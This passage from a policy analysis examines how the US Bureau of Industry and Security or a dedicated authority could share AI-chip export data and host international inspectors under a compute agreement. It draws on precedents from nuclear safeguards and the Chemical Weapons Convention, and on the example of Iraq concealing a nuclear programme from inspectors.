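Checking workloads without exposing them is harder. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that would intercept the data passing between chips so that it could be checked against the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. The checks would run on small computer clusters that both sides had helped secure, so inspectors could learn the result without seeing the model or the code. Security features inside the chips could give a more precise record, but owners might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

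A network tap would also work well for spying, which is one reason Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the design. They expect that until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably get around both the taps and the chips' own security features. Interviews with staff could start much sooner, but an engineer may reveal more sensitive information than a meter would collect.

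Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if inspectors can choose the questions. An inspector who repeatedly asks whether a site has more than a given number of chips can halve the range of possible counts each time. Twenty questions are enough to find the exact number among a million possibilities. Negotiators should therefore fix the questions in the agreement and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

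## What US law lets an export-control agency share

Layered declarations and sealed lists are useful only if the agency holding the data is legally allowed to share some of it with an international body. One argument against making BIS the counterpart is that it could not share any, because US law keeps export records confidential.

"Could not" might mean that a statute forbids BIS to share the data, that the law leaves the choice to a senior official, or that BIS is free to share but unlikely to do so, given its habits and mission. Only Congress could lift a statutory prohibition, while a president could settle a matter of discretion with an order. Reluctance within BIS would be harder to change through either legislation or an order.

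*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and whether anyone uses them for prohibited purposes. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could put these checks in place in about a year, and that the checks could also help monitor future international agreements. To help with that monitoring, BIS would have to share at least some of the results abroad.

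### The wording of section 1761(h)

The main rule is section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)). The government must withhold most of what BIS collects from "public disclosure", even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release would be in the national interest. It may withhold other information obtained under the act only where a statute permits it.

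The exception covers information from licence applications, reporting requirements, investigations and other work under the act, which includes nearly everything BIS holds on chips.

It also covers information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation". BIS could therefore refuse a journalist's request for any part of China's declaration that it received through its export-control work. Congress may have used "furnished" because it expected BIS to send information to treaty partners, though the word could equally refer to what companies furnish to BIS. Either way, the clause only protects the information from publication and does not authorise anyone to send it abroad.

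Other parts of section 1761(h) cover sharing within the US government. The chair or the senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand the records, and the committee must keep confidential material secret unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange information with one another, and BIS may share licensing and enforcement information with other federal agencies case by case. Congress did not mention foreign governments or international bodies.

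A lawyer who wanted to stop BIS sharing would emphasise that omission, arguing that Congress had no need to allow case-by-case sharing with another federal department if BIS could already show its files to anyone as long as it did not make them public. A lawyer on the other side would reply that Congress banned only public disclosure, and that a confidential report to inspectors is not public. The text supports the reply. The Secretary can also release the information to the public by finding that this serves the national interest, and it would be odd if the Secretary could not release it to a few inspectors.

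### The Justice Department's 1981 opinion

The executive branch faced a similar question under the previous law, the Export Administration Act of 1979. Section 12(c) of that act also kept licensing information from "public disclosure" unless the Secretary found release to be in the national interest. In *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Commerce Department could routinely pass such information to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

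The office first read section 12(c) as banning disclosure to the public, but not sharing between agencies. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 permitted agencies to share information collected on standard forms. For other information, the office accepted that sharing might need a legal basis, and it found one in the Secretary's power to publish. It reasoned that an official who may publish a record in the national interest may also take the smaller step of showing it to a few other officials. The Secretary could make the national-interest finding for a whole class of information at once, and the president could direct the Secretary to make it, as President Carter had done.

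The opinion concerned only federal agencies. How much of it extends to foreign recipients?

The argument from the power to publish extends quite well to foreign recipients, because it does not depend on the recipient's nationality. The distinction between the public and a confidential reader also extends quite well. The Paperwork Reduction Act does not help, since it covers only exchanges between federal agencies. The Act also made officials who received shared information liable to the same penalties for leaking it as the officials who had collected it. An inspector employed by an international body would not face those penalties unless Congress extended them.

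The debates in Congress are the best reason for caution. In 1979 a Senate committee did not want foreign or domestic competitors to learn the value, parties and shipping dates of American exports. One congressman warned that foreign competitors would benefit in particular, and Senator Orrin Hatch added that licence applications contained sensitive national-security information. A Chinese official reading American chip records is close to what they feared. However, this is mainly a reason for a Secretary to refuse to make the finding, and a weaker reason to think that the Secretary lacks the power.

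The opinion is also the executive branch's view, and no court has to follow it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, discussed section 12(c) in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003). The Wisconsin Project had requested records of licence applications for exports to China and four other countries. The Commerce Department released totals but withheld the details, and the court upheld the withholding, with one judge dissenting. Because the case was about public access, it did not settle what the department may share with treaty partners. But the department's willingness to release totals is encouraging for a layered declaration, in which most readers would see only totals.

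### What other departments and BIS already share

The State Department, which licenses arms exports, works under almost the same wording. The Arms Export Control Act bars "public disclosure" of licensing information unless the Secretary of State finds that release is in the national interest. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information*, the Secretary has made a standing finding in favour of sharing information with foreign governments for law-enforcement or regulatory purposes. The finding also covers groups of states that coordinate their export controls.

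The Secretary of Commerce could presumably make a similar finding for an international verification body. The State Department's example suggests that a formal finding is necessary, or at least prudent, even when the recipient will keep the information confidential. BIS might therefore not be safe relying only on the argument that inspectors are not the public.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already prepares data for international use, including for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Under BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* rules, exporters of certain sensitive goods report twice a year on the type of item, the number of units and the country of destination. For conventional arms, BIS compiles quantities and recipient states for both Wassenaar and a United Nations register.

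Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the members are not all American allies, but China does not belong. The precedent is also limited because the Wassenaar reports contain only quantities by country. Chip inspectors would need the customer's address and the machines' serial numbers. Exporters must give BIS this information when they send certain powerful computers to some destinations, but the Wassenaar reports do not require it.

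No statute clearly forbids BIS to share export data with an international body, and the decision probably rests with the Secretary of Commerce and ultimately the president. That is enough for a trial exchange of data but a poor basis for a treaty, because a Secretary who authorised quarterly reports in March could stop them in June. The U.S. Code also exempts export-control work from the usual provisions for court review of agency decisions, so it would be hard for a company to stop BIS from sharing its data or for anyone to make BIS continue.

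### Stricter wording for chips at home

BIS would have to collect data on domestic chips under some other law, with its own confidentiality rule. BIS's abandoned 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act. For industry surveys under that act, the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) provides that protected answers "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the Under Secretary who heads BIS finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

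The ban looks wider than the one in section 1761(h) because it lacks the word "public". The 1981 opinion dealt with the same phrase, which Congress had used in section 12(c) for older export records. The office admitted that the phrase could bar disclosure to anybody outside the Commerce Department, but concluded from the debates in Congress that it barred disclosure only to the public.

A cautious lawyer would not assume that the same conclusion holds for the Defense Production Act, which has a different history. An official who risked prison would want a written finding from the head of BIS before sending anything to inspectors. The head of BIS would still have discretion over that finding, but a mistake would have more serious consequences, and these are the data inspectors would need most.

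### Laws written with foreign recipients in mind

When Congress and the Commerce Department have wanted information shared abroad, they have been able to provide for it in a sentence or two. The table lists three such provisions alongside section 1761(h).

| Provision | Foreign recipients | Duty or choice | Would it suit a body that includes China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, 22 U.S.C. 6744 | The treaty's secretariat and other member states | Duty | Yes, as a model |
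| Investment law of 2025, 50 U.S.C. 4588 | Governments of allies and partners | Choice | No |
| Technology supply-chain rule, 15 CFR 791.102 | Governments of allies and partners that ask | Choice | No |
| Section 1761(h) | None named | Choice, through a national-interest finding | Possibly |

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare certain chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section for that treaty exempts companies' confidential information from Freedom of Information requests. But the information "shall be disclosed or otherwise provided" to the OPCW's secretariat or other member states as the treaty requires. No American official has to decide each year whether reporting is in the national interest.

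Congress paired this duty with protection for companies. An official who wilfully leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years. The section also applies to the secretariat's employees, although prosecuting an international official would be difficult. To release a company's information in the national interest, the government must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear any objection. That procedure does not apply to ordinary treaty reports, so a company cannot use it to delay a declaration.

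BIS helps to carry out this law, and its regulation *Disclosure of confidential business information* describes what happens to the data. The OPCW classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. The United States marks all the facility information in its declarations "protected", and may use "highly protected" for business secrets that inspectors see on a visit. Inspectors must keep these secrets for five years after they leave the job. The OPCW may share some confidential information from declarations with other member states, including China, on request.

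Companies must notify BIS before exporting the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The confidentiality provisions of the chemical weapons act do not cover these notices, so BIS protects them under its ordinary export rules. The United States still sends such notices to the OPCW's secretariat. BIS therefore already treats export confidentiality as compatible with reporting to an international body, at least where a treaty requires the report.

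The allied-sharing provisions are much narrower. Congress added 50 U.S.C. 4588 in December 2025 in a law on American investment in sensitive foreign technology. That section, *Exemption from disclosure* (2025), lets the responsible secretary give information to a government entity of "a United States ally or partner", but only as far as national security requires. Commerce's rule on foreign technology in American communications networks, *Confidentiality of information* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, has a similar limit and also requires a request from the other government.

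If Belfield is right that an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, wording like this might be nearly enough. The drafters would still have to add the agency itself, because it is not a government. The wording would not work for an agreement with China, which is not an "ally or partner".

Both provisions also allow disclosure when the parties consent. The largest chip owners might agree to this if it spared them a stricter law. But a register built on consent would leave out any company that refused, and those companies might be the ones of most interest.

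### Trade secrets and classified information

Other laws may still bar BIS from sharing information that a confidentiality rule allows it to share. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets, operations or confidential statistics without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job. The number of chips at a company's unannounced data centre could easily count as protected information under this law.

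The authority to disclose does not have to be very specific. The Department of Justice opinion cites an earlier ruling that a disclosure is lawful if the law authorises it "in a general way". Subpoenas and proper requests from congressional committees have been enough, and a regulation can be too, provided the statute behind it includes the power to waive confidentiality. A clear clause on treaty reporting would remove the doubt. Without one, each official who handled a declaration would rely on the Secretary's finding and on the department's lawyers being right about it.

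Classified information is a separate problem, because a finding by the Secretary of Commerce does not declassify a Pentagon document. When Congress passed a law to carry out the Additional Protocol, it stated that nothing in the law permitted officials to give classified information to the IAEA. The U.S. Code also bars the government from declaring Defense and Energy Department sites of "direct national security significance" under the protocol.

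A law on chips would probably contain similar exclusions. If officials then classified the chip counts of the largest commercial data centres, no counterpart could include them in a declaration, even if its own statute allowed it.

The same nuclear law also slows declarations. The president must send Congress the list of sites at least 60 days before declaring them to the IAEA, and certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each one. If Congress required this for data centres, it would use up half the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for the first chip register. Adding or removing a site would require another 60 days' notice, and their scheme requires an updated register at least every 90 days. Negotiators would have to lengthen the deadlines or persuade Congress to accept shorter notice.

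### Whether BIS would share in practice

Even where the law permits BIS to share information, it may do so poorly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State on licence applications. It found that BIS did not give them ready access to all the relevant information, which was spread over several classified and unclassified systems. If other US departments cannot easily see BIS's files, a foreign inspector is unlikely to get prompt answers from those files. Part of the problem is old and scattered record-keeping, which BIS could avoid in a new chip register by designing it with outside users in mind.

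BIS's dealings with allies have been uneven. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025), four members of Congress objected to plans for BIS to cut back regular talks with allies, including a joint council with the European Union. All four were in the opposition party, and the report dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence of how BIS would behave under a treaty.

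American export-control officials have cooperated a good deal with other countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* traces this cooperation back to 1949. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through an informal committee that worked largely out of public view. BIS inherited this practice of sharing secrets with allies about a common rival, but it has much less experience reporting to a body that includes the rival.

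Leads on smuggling would be especially hard to obtain. BIS can run undercover investigations and set up front companies for them. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic authorities may share what they learn from operations against chip smugglers with the international verification effort, but do not require it. Given the choice, investigators would probably wait until a case was over before sharing what they had learned.

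A 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on certain licence applications and checks on foreign customers. Congress could already have requested all of this information, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Lawmakers evidently thought that being able to ask was not enough, even though they have far more influence over BIS than an international body would have.

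The concern that sharing is "unlikely in practice" is therefore reasonable for a voluntary arrangement, especially one with China. It is weaker when the agency has a statutory duty. BIS has such a duty for chemicals, and it also hosts international inspectors in that field.

### The clause a dedicated authority would need

Section 1761(h) would not initially apply to a new compute authority, but the trade-secrets law and the classification rules would still limit what its staff could share, just as they limit BIS's staff.

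The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is much closer to a dedicated authority than BIS is, but it still has an express rule for sharing information internationally. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the NRC "will furnish to the IAEA" the safeguards information that operators submit, with some exceptions. An operator can ask the NRC not to send a particularly sensitive document. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can examine the document instead.

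Under the NRC's rule, withholding information from the public does not by itself require the NRC to withhold it from the IAEA. Section 1761(h) leaves that question open.

A confidentiality clause alone would not settle whether a compute authority could share information with an international verifier. The U.S. Code's *Protection of confidentiality of information* section for the Additional Protocol exempts nuclear declarations from Freedom of Information requests, but it does not require anyone to send them to the IAEA. If Congress gave a compute authority only a clause of that kind, its lawyers would soon be arguing about public and private disclosure. Companies might also sue to delay the first declaration, since a new authority would not automatically have BIS's exemption from ordinary court review.

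A good clause for chips would require reporting, as the chemical law does. It would name the international body and list the data the body may receive. Like the NRC's rule, it would let the most sensitive records stay in the country, where inspectors could read them. Congress could put the clause in the act implementing the agreement and assign the reporting duty to either agency. Congress would not have to repeal section 1761(h) to choose BIS, which already prepares chemical declarations while keeping its export files closed to the public.

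## Export-control agencies that already host international inspectors

BIS staff have escorted international inspectors around American chemical plants since 2000, and BIS officially hosts some IAEA visits. An export-control agency can therefore do at least part of a counterpart's work. Whether BIS could do the same for AI chips depends on how closely chip inspections would resemble these visits and how much BIS could lose by hosting them.

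### BIS's role in IAEA visits

Most IAEA inspections in the United States are routine visits to facilities that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses or the Energy Department runs, and they do not involve BIS. In *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, White-Horton and Lane count between 700 and 1,000 of these inspections since 1981, including more than 600 at five Energy Department facilities.

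BIS became involved through the Additional Protocol, which took effect in the United States in 2009. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* (2008) makes BIS the "point of contact" for complementary access, short-notice visits to check whether a declaration is correct and complete. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol*, BIS's rules apply everywhere in the country except at NRC-licensed sites, sites licensed by state governments under agreements with the NRC, and locations belonging to the Departments of Energy, Defense and State or the CIA. That leaves uranium mines, factories that make parts for reactors or enrichment plants, and laboratories that study the nuclear fuel cycle without handling nuclear material.

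The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Supporting Statement 0694-0135* counts 63 reporting locations for 2022, 37 under BIS's rules and 26 under those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also counts 11 larger sites that the NRC regulates. Two part-time Commerce employees and one full-time NRC employee handled the reports.

### A visit from first report to final letter

Suppose an American company makes zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel. It has no nuclear material and no NRC licence, so it reports to BIS. By 31 January it files a short form giving its location, capacity and previous year's output. BIS combines the form with reports from other companies and agencies, and the United States sends the annual declaration to the IAEA by 15 May.

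If the IAEA then notices that the company's output does not fit the IAEA's other information, it must normally let the US government explain before drawing a conclusion or asking for a visit. BIS forwards the question in writing, and the company has 15 calendar days to answer. The IAEA can skip this step if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit.

If the answer does not settle the matter, the IAEA can request access with at least 24 hours' notice. Under the rules, BIS faxes the company a notice that gives the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing the site, the planned activities and the inspectors' names. The company has four hours to consent. If it does not, BIS seeks an administrative warrant, a court order that allows an official inspection without the owner's agreement. The company can ask BIS to send an advance team, free of charge, to help it prepare.

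A Commerce Department official leads the host team. Under the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* section, American officials must accompany the inspectors at all times. Other agencies may send people, but the rules exclude employees of the three federal agencies that enforce pollution, workplace-safety and mine-safety laws, so a company can admit the IAEA without worrying that a safety inspector will join the visit and fine it.

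For these visits, the Code of Federal Regulations defines BIS as including its Export Enforcement arm, so the rules do not exclude BIS's own investigators. This hardly matters to a company that makes tubes, but a data-centre operator with Chinese customers would probably want export investigators excluded too.

At the site, the company may spend up to an hour briefing the inspectors. They can then look around, measure radiation and read the records behind the company's report. They can see shipping and production figures, but not financial, pricing, personnel, patent or most research records unless the host team's leader decides they need to.

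The host team can also use managed access, for example by removing papers from offices or covering equipment. If this prevents the inspectors from answering their question, the host team must make "every reasonable effort" to find another way. The inspectors may talk freely to their headquarters, but need the host team's consent to take away a document, photograph or sample.

The IAEA must report what it did within 60 days of the visit, and any findings within 30 days of reaching them. BIS forwards the final report to the company, considers the company's comments when preparing its own, and sends a letter listing anything the company still has to correct.

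Much of this procedure would work in a data centre, but the deadlines would be too long because chips are easy to move. An operator that had 15 days to answer a question about missing servers could borrow replacements from another site before the inspectors arrived. Even 24 hours is enough to load servers onto a truck. Negotiators would need to let inspectors skip the written question more readily, or require cameras and seals to be installed beforehand.

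BIS has also had little chance to practise hosting IAEA inspectors. Hanks's *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States* reports that by 2021 the IAEA had made two complementary access visits in the country, both in 2010. One was to a nuclear fuel plant in Virginia and the other to a metals company in Pennsylvania. Hanks does not name the hosts, but fuel plants need an NRC licence, so the NRC would normally have hosted the first visit. BIS had therefore probably hosted one at most. Its nuclear role shows that American law can make an export-control agency a host, but is little evidence of how well the agency would do the job.

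### The national security exclusion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept safeguards, because it is one of the five states the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) explains why the United States accepted them anyway. During the treaty negotiations in the 1960s, several industrial countries without nuclear weapons objected that inspections would disrupt their companies and expose trade secrets, while competitors in nuclear-weapon states would escape both. To answer this complaint, the United States offered in 1967 to open its civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA. It later signed the Additional Protocol for much the same reason.

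The United States kept a national security exclusion in both agreements. Under the Additional Protocol, it can refuse access to activities of "direct national security significance", and to locations or information connected with them. The US government alone decides what qualifies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol* page notes that the model protocol for states without nuclear weapons contains no such article.

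IAEA inspectors also need the government's prior permission to see technical data on weapons, which the State Department controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The company has to tell the host team where such data are. If the tube maker also made missile parts, the inspectors could still visit the tube line while the host team covered the missile parts or chose a route that avoided them. If the government could not allow the inspectors in at all, BIS could offer them access to a neighbouring site or another way to answer their question.

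These exclusions do little harm in nuclear safeguards because everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, so the IAEA is not trying to find out whether the country has diverted uranium to build a first bomb. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would be checking the United States for the activity that the agreement limited, and an equally broad exclusion could hide it.

Suppose the United States declared a million H100s and excluded another 50,000 on national security grounds. Running at half their peak speed, the excluded chips would take about 11 hours to pass 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and about 460 days to reach 10^27. The same exclusion would ruin a strict agreement but might be tolerable in one that restricted only the largest runs.

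It would also be hard to decide which data centres qualified. Large cloud companies serve military customers as well as ordinary businesses, and a chip can switch between the two in minutes. If one military customer were enough to exclude a building, some of the largest commercial data centres in the United States could be left out of the declaration. Inspectors would lose less information if the country still had to declare the number of chips in every excluded building, even if inspectors could not see what the chips were doing.

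### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test of BIS as a host, because the United States is a full member with no special status and inspectors come regularly. However, Congress let the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

The OPCW, the convention's verification body, first notifies the State Department, which notifies the company. At the same time, BIS asks the company whether it consents and whether it wants help. As with nuclear visits, BIS seeks a warrant if the company refuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* describes what follows:

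1. The company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours.
2. They tour the site, usually by car, and then inspect the declared plants on foot.
3. They compare the company's records with the declaration, a copy of which they have brought with them.
4. They draft their preliminary findings, and BIS and the company check the draft for mistakes.
5. The leaders of both teams sign the findings. The OPCW sends a final report to the State Department about two weeks after the inspectors return.

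A routine inspection can last up to 96 hours at plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals covered by the convention, and up to 24 hours at most other plants. BIS can extend either limit after consulting the company.

The record-keeping is close to what a chip register would need. For the more dangerous commercial chemicals, inspectors ask for a material balance, like a fuel plant's, covering the previous three years and the current year to date. The company has to explain any gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* tells companies to organise their files so that inspectors can get quickly from the annual total to the sheet for a single batch. A data centre could organise its records the same way, so that inspectors could get from its total number of chips to the delivery note for one server.

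BIS had hosted 67 of these inspections by February 2006 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) and reached 100 in 2008, when it announced that there had been no reported loss of confidential business information (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). That is encouraging, but the agency was describing its own record, and a company might never find out that an inspector had passed on a secret.

The pace has since increased. BIS's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025) counts 21 inspections in a year. On average, each inspection cost the government $24,731 and the company $11,928. Three full-time employees process the declarations. The data are stored behind a firewall on a restricted section of the Commerce Department's network, so BIS already has some experience keeping treaty records separate from its other files.

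At the same price, hosting one visit a year to each of 500 data centres would cost the government about $12 million. Chip inspections would probably cost more, because counting thousands of servers takes longer than walking round a chemical plant. Continuous monitoring would cost far more, because staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays. If two officials had to accompany inspectors around the clock at 100 data centres, the counterpart would need about 1,000 escorts. BIS's experience with short visits would be of limited use in running an operation that large.

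Some of the methods that protect secrets in a chemical plant would obstruct some inspections of a data centre. BIS advises companies to cover equipment, black out unrelated figures and log off computers. Inspectors could still count chips if a data centre took these steps. But if they needed to check whether the chips were training a forbidden model, logging off the computers would hide that activity from them.

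### How the United States divides treaty work

The United States has no single counterpart for either treaty. The table shows how it divides the main tasks.

| Agency | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Sends the list of facilities open to inspection to Congress and then the IAEA | Acts as the official National Authority and sends declarations to the OPCW |
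| BIS | Collects reports from companies outside the NRC's remit, compiles the Additional Protocol declaration, and hosts visits to those companies | Collects companies' declarations and hosts inspections of industry |
| NRC | Regulates licensed plants, enforces their accounting duties and hosts complementary access there | No regular role |
| Energy Department | Handles visits to its own sites | Handles inspections of its own sites |
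| Defense Department | Handles access to its own sites and helps review security risks | Handles inspections of its own sites |

The NRC chairs an interagency committee that coordinates the nuclear work. It also hosts visits to its licensees, but the licensees send their Additional Protocol reports to Commerce, which runs the national reporting system. One agency can therefore compile a declaration while another hosts the inspectors.

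The division between the NRC and BIS follows each agency's existing knowledge and legal powers. The NRC already inspects reactors, so it can tell whether a reactor operator's answer makes sense. BIS already deals with companies that make sensitive equipment. No agency licenses data centres for the number of chips they hold, so a compute agreement would start without an equivalent of the NRC. Congress would have to choose between creating one and extending BIS's work from exports to domestic stocks of chips.

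A drawback of dividing the work is that inspectors with a question about one company may need answers from three departments, and each can blame another for a delay. The United States has managed with this arrangement while hosting 21 chemical inspections a year and hardly any complementary access. An agreement that required a new chip register every 90 days would strain the arrangement far more.

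### Germany, Japan and Australia

Like BIS, Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) has treaty duties. It licenses exports of arms and dual-use goods, collects German companies' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and accompanies OPCW inspectors to industrial sites. The Foreign Office is the official National Authority, so the division of responsibilities resembles the American one.

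In Japan, different parts of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) license exports and administer the law under which chemical companies make their declarations. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry, handles nuclear safeguards and also regulates reactor safety.

Australia keeps treaty work further from export control. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, in the foreign affairs portfolio, handles both nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Defence Department licenses exports of arms and most dual-use goods. The safeguards office also tracks Australian uranium after it leaves the country, using reports that buyer governments, including China's, have agreed to provide. A treaty office can therefore track sensitive exports to a rival without deciding which dual-use goods the rival may buy.

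Australia depends on foreign governments' reports for this work. Those reports would be little help in finding chips that a smuggler had also hidden from the foreign government, or that the government was glad to receive. Australia would need investigators to find those chips.

The three countries organise the work in different ways, and all meet their treaty duties. None of them has had an agency host inspectors while also trying to stop another member of the same treaty from acquiring the goods those inspectors count.

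### What carries over to AI chips

BIS's treaty record addresses some practical doubts. The agency knows how to write reporting rules for private companies, get a warrant when one refuses entry, and show foreign inspectors a factory without revealing its secrets. It has also dealt with the OPCW, an international body that includes China. For nuclear inspections, American law bars nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. China is not on that list, so its nationals are not automatically excluded, though the United States must still approve each inspector.

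BIS's record of hosting inspectors offers much less evidence about its conflict of interest. BIS controls exports of dangerous chemicals and some nuclear equipment, but an American chemical plant's declaration is little help in deciding what China may buy. With chips, the connection would be direct, because the January 2026 policy ties exports of chips such as the H200 to sales within the United States. A lower figure for domestic sales could mean fewer chips for China, and BIS would be responsible for both numbers.

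Treaty work is also a minor part of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does. In the 2025 financial year, it completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The report's main text does not mention treaty inspections. This is weak evidence of neglect, because Congress asked for a report on export controls, but the report does suggest which work wins attention and promotion. A small treaty unit might struggle to get priority when its needs conflicted with those of a major smuggling case.

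### A question about smuggled chips

Such conflicts are likely, because BIS investigates companies whose records inspectors would want to check. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS helped lead the investigation.

Suppose the United States and China have an agreement under which both declare their chips. Inspectors compare a manufacturer's sales records with the American register and find that a distributor in Texas bought 250 servers, containing 2,000 chips, which the register doesn't list at any American site. The inspectors ask where the chips are.

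BIS already suspects that the distributor shipped them to China through Malaysia. It has an informant inside the company and expects to make arrests in three months. Under a procedure like the nuclear one, the counterpart would have to ask the distributor, which would have 15 days to reply.

If BIS is the only counterpart, its treaty staff can ask its investigators and learn the likely answer the same day, but using that answer is harder. A full reply would go to an international body with Chinese officials on its board and could expose the informant. If BIS said it had no idea where the chips were, it would be lying to the inspectors. Forwarding the question to the distributor would warn the suspects. BIS could ask the inspectors to wait, but the Chinese government would then have reason to wonder whether BIS was protecting an investigation or hiding 2,000 American chips.

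A dedicated authority with no access to BIS's files would write to the distributor at once. The distributor might send back a forged invoice showing a sale to a company in Ohio. The authority's officials would visit the address, find an empty office and truthfully tell the inspectors that the chips were missing and the invoice was false. But they would have unknowingly alerted the suspects, and BIS might lose its case as a result. The officials also could not trace the chips to Malaysia, so their answer would be of limited value to the inspectors.

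In a third arrangement, the dedicated authority hosts the inspectors and signs the declaration, while BIS keeps its investigative files. Before contacting the distributor, the authority asks BIS whether it objects. BIS asks it to wait but does not explain why. The authority then tells the inspectors that 2,000 chips are unaccounted for, gives a deadline for a fuller answer, and corrects the national total. It can still take the inspectors to other American sites to check whether the servers were moved there. After the arrests, BIS gives the authority the shipping records, with the informant's name removed.

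| Arrangement | First answer to inspectors | Risk to the investigation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS alone | Fast, but BIS may have to withhold what it knows | Moderate, since BIS can control the timing | Inspectors cannot tell caution from concealment |
| Dedicated authority alone | Honest but incomplete | High, because the authority may warn the suspects | Nobody at the authority can trace chips abroad |
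| Dedicated authority as host, BIS keeps its files | Honest about the gap, with details later | Low if the two agencies consult first | BIS can delay answers |

The third arrangement handles this case best, but only if BIS cannot withhold information indefinitely by citing an investigation. Otherwise, the authority would just be passing on BIS's refusals. BIS might, for instance, have to release its information after 90 days unless a judge confirmed that a real case was still open. The judge would not have to tell the inspectors anything about the case.

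Congress would also have to decide what the authority gives BIS in return. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the government to disclose companies' confidential chemical data to other federal agencies to enforce the chemical weapons act "or any other law". If Congress copied that clause, BIS's investigators could ask for any part of the chip register that would help an export case. A narrower clause could let BIS ask about a particular company or serial number without searching the whole register. That would have been enough in this case, since BIS already suspected the distributor.

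China might also declare the servers itself. If it listed their serial numbers, the international body could match them with the manufacturer's records and close the gap in the American accounts without seeing any of BIS's files. But China would have little reason to list smuggled chips if the United States could use the match to prosecute the sellers or blacklist the buyers. Before the first declarations, the two governments would have to agree on whether either could use a declaration as evidence in an export case.

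## Whether inspectors can rely on a counterpart its government controls

Even if the chip register moved from BIS to a new authority, the American government could order that authority to falsify it. Many proposals for AI regulators ask for an "independent" body without saying what it should be independent of. A counterpart is independent of its government if ministers cannot change its findings, and independent of industry if the companies it checks have no influence over its staff, budget or conclusions. Technical competence, which is separate from both, means its staff can tell a false record from a true one.

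An agency can have some of these properties but not others. For example, a university laboratory might be highly competent and free of ministers' control, yet depend on grants from a chip company.

It is hard to imagine a counterpart that is fully independent of its government, because counterparts sign declarations on the state's behalf. Brundage instead looks for credibility in the international body's expertise, professional norms and multinational staff. Two nuclear cases help show how much a national counterpart can add to that credibility.

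### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared. By 1991 Iraq also had a secret weapons programme with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay. Both men served on IAEA teams in Iraq after the Gulf War.

The programme developed inside the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission's research site at Tuwaitha held the reactors that the IAEA inspected, and from 1982 Iraqi engineers built several generations of uranium-enrichment machines there. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the Commission's vice chairman, appears to have led the work. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997), nearly all of the work moved in late 1988 to the ministry in charge of military industry, where Jaffar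 became deputy minister.

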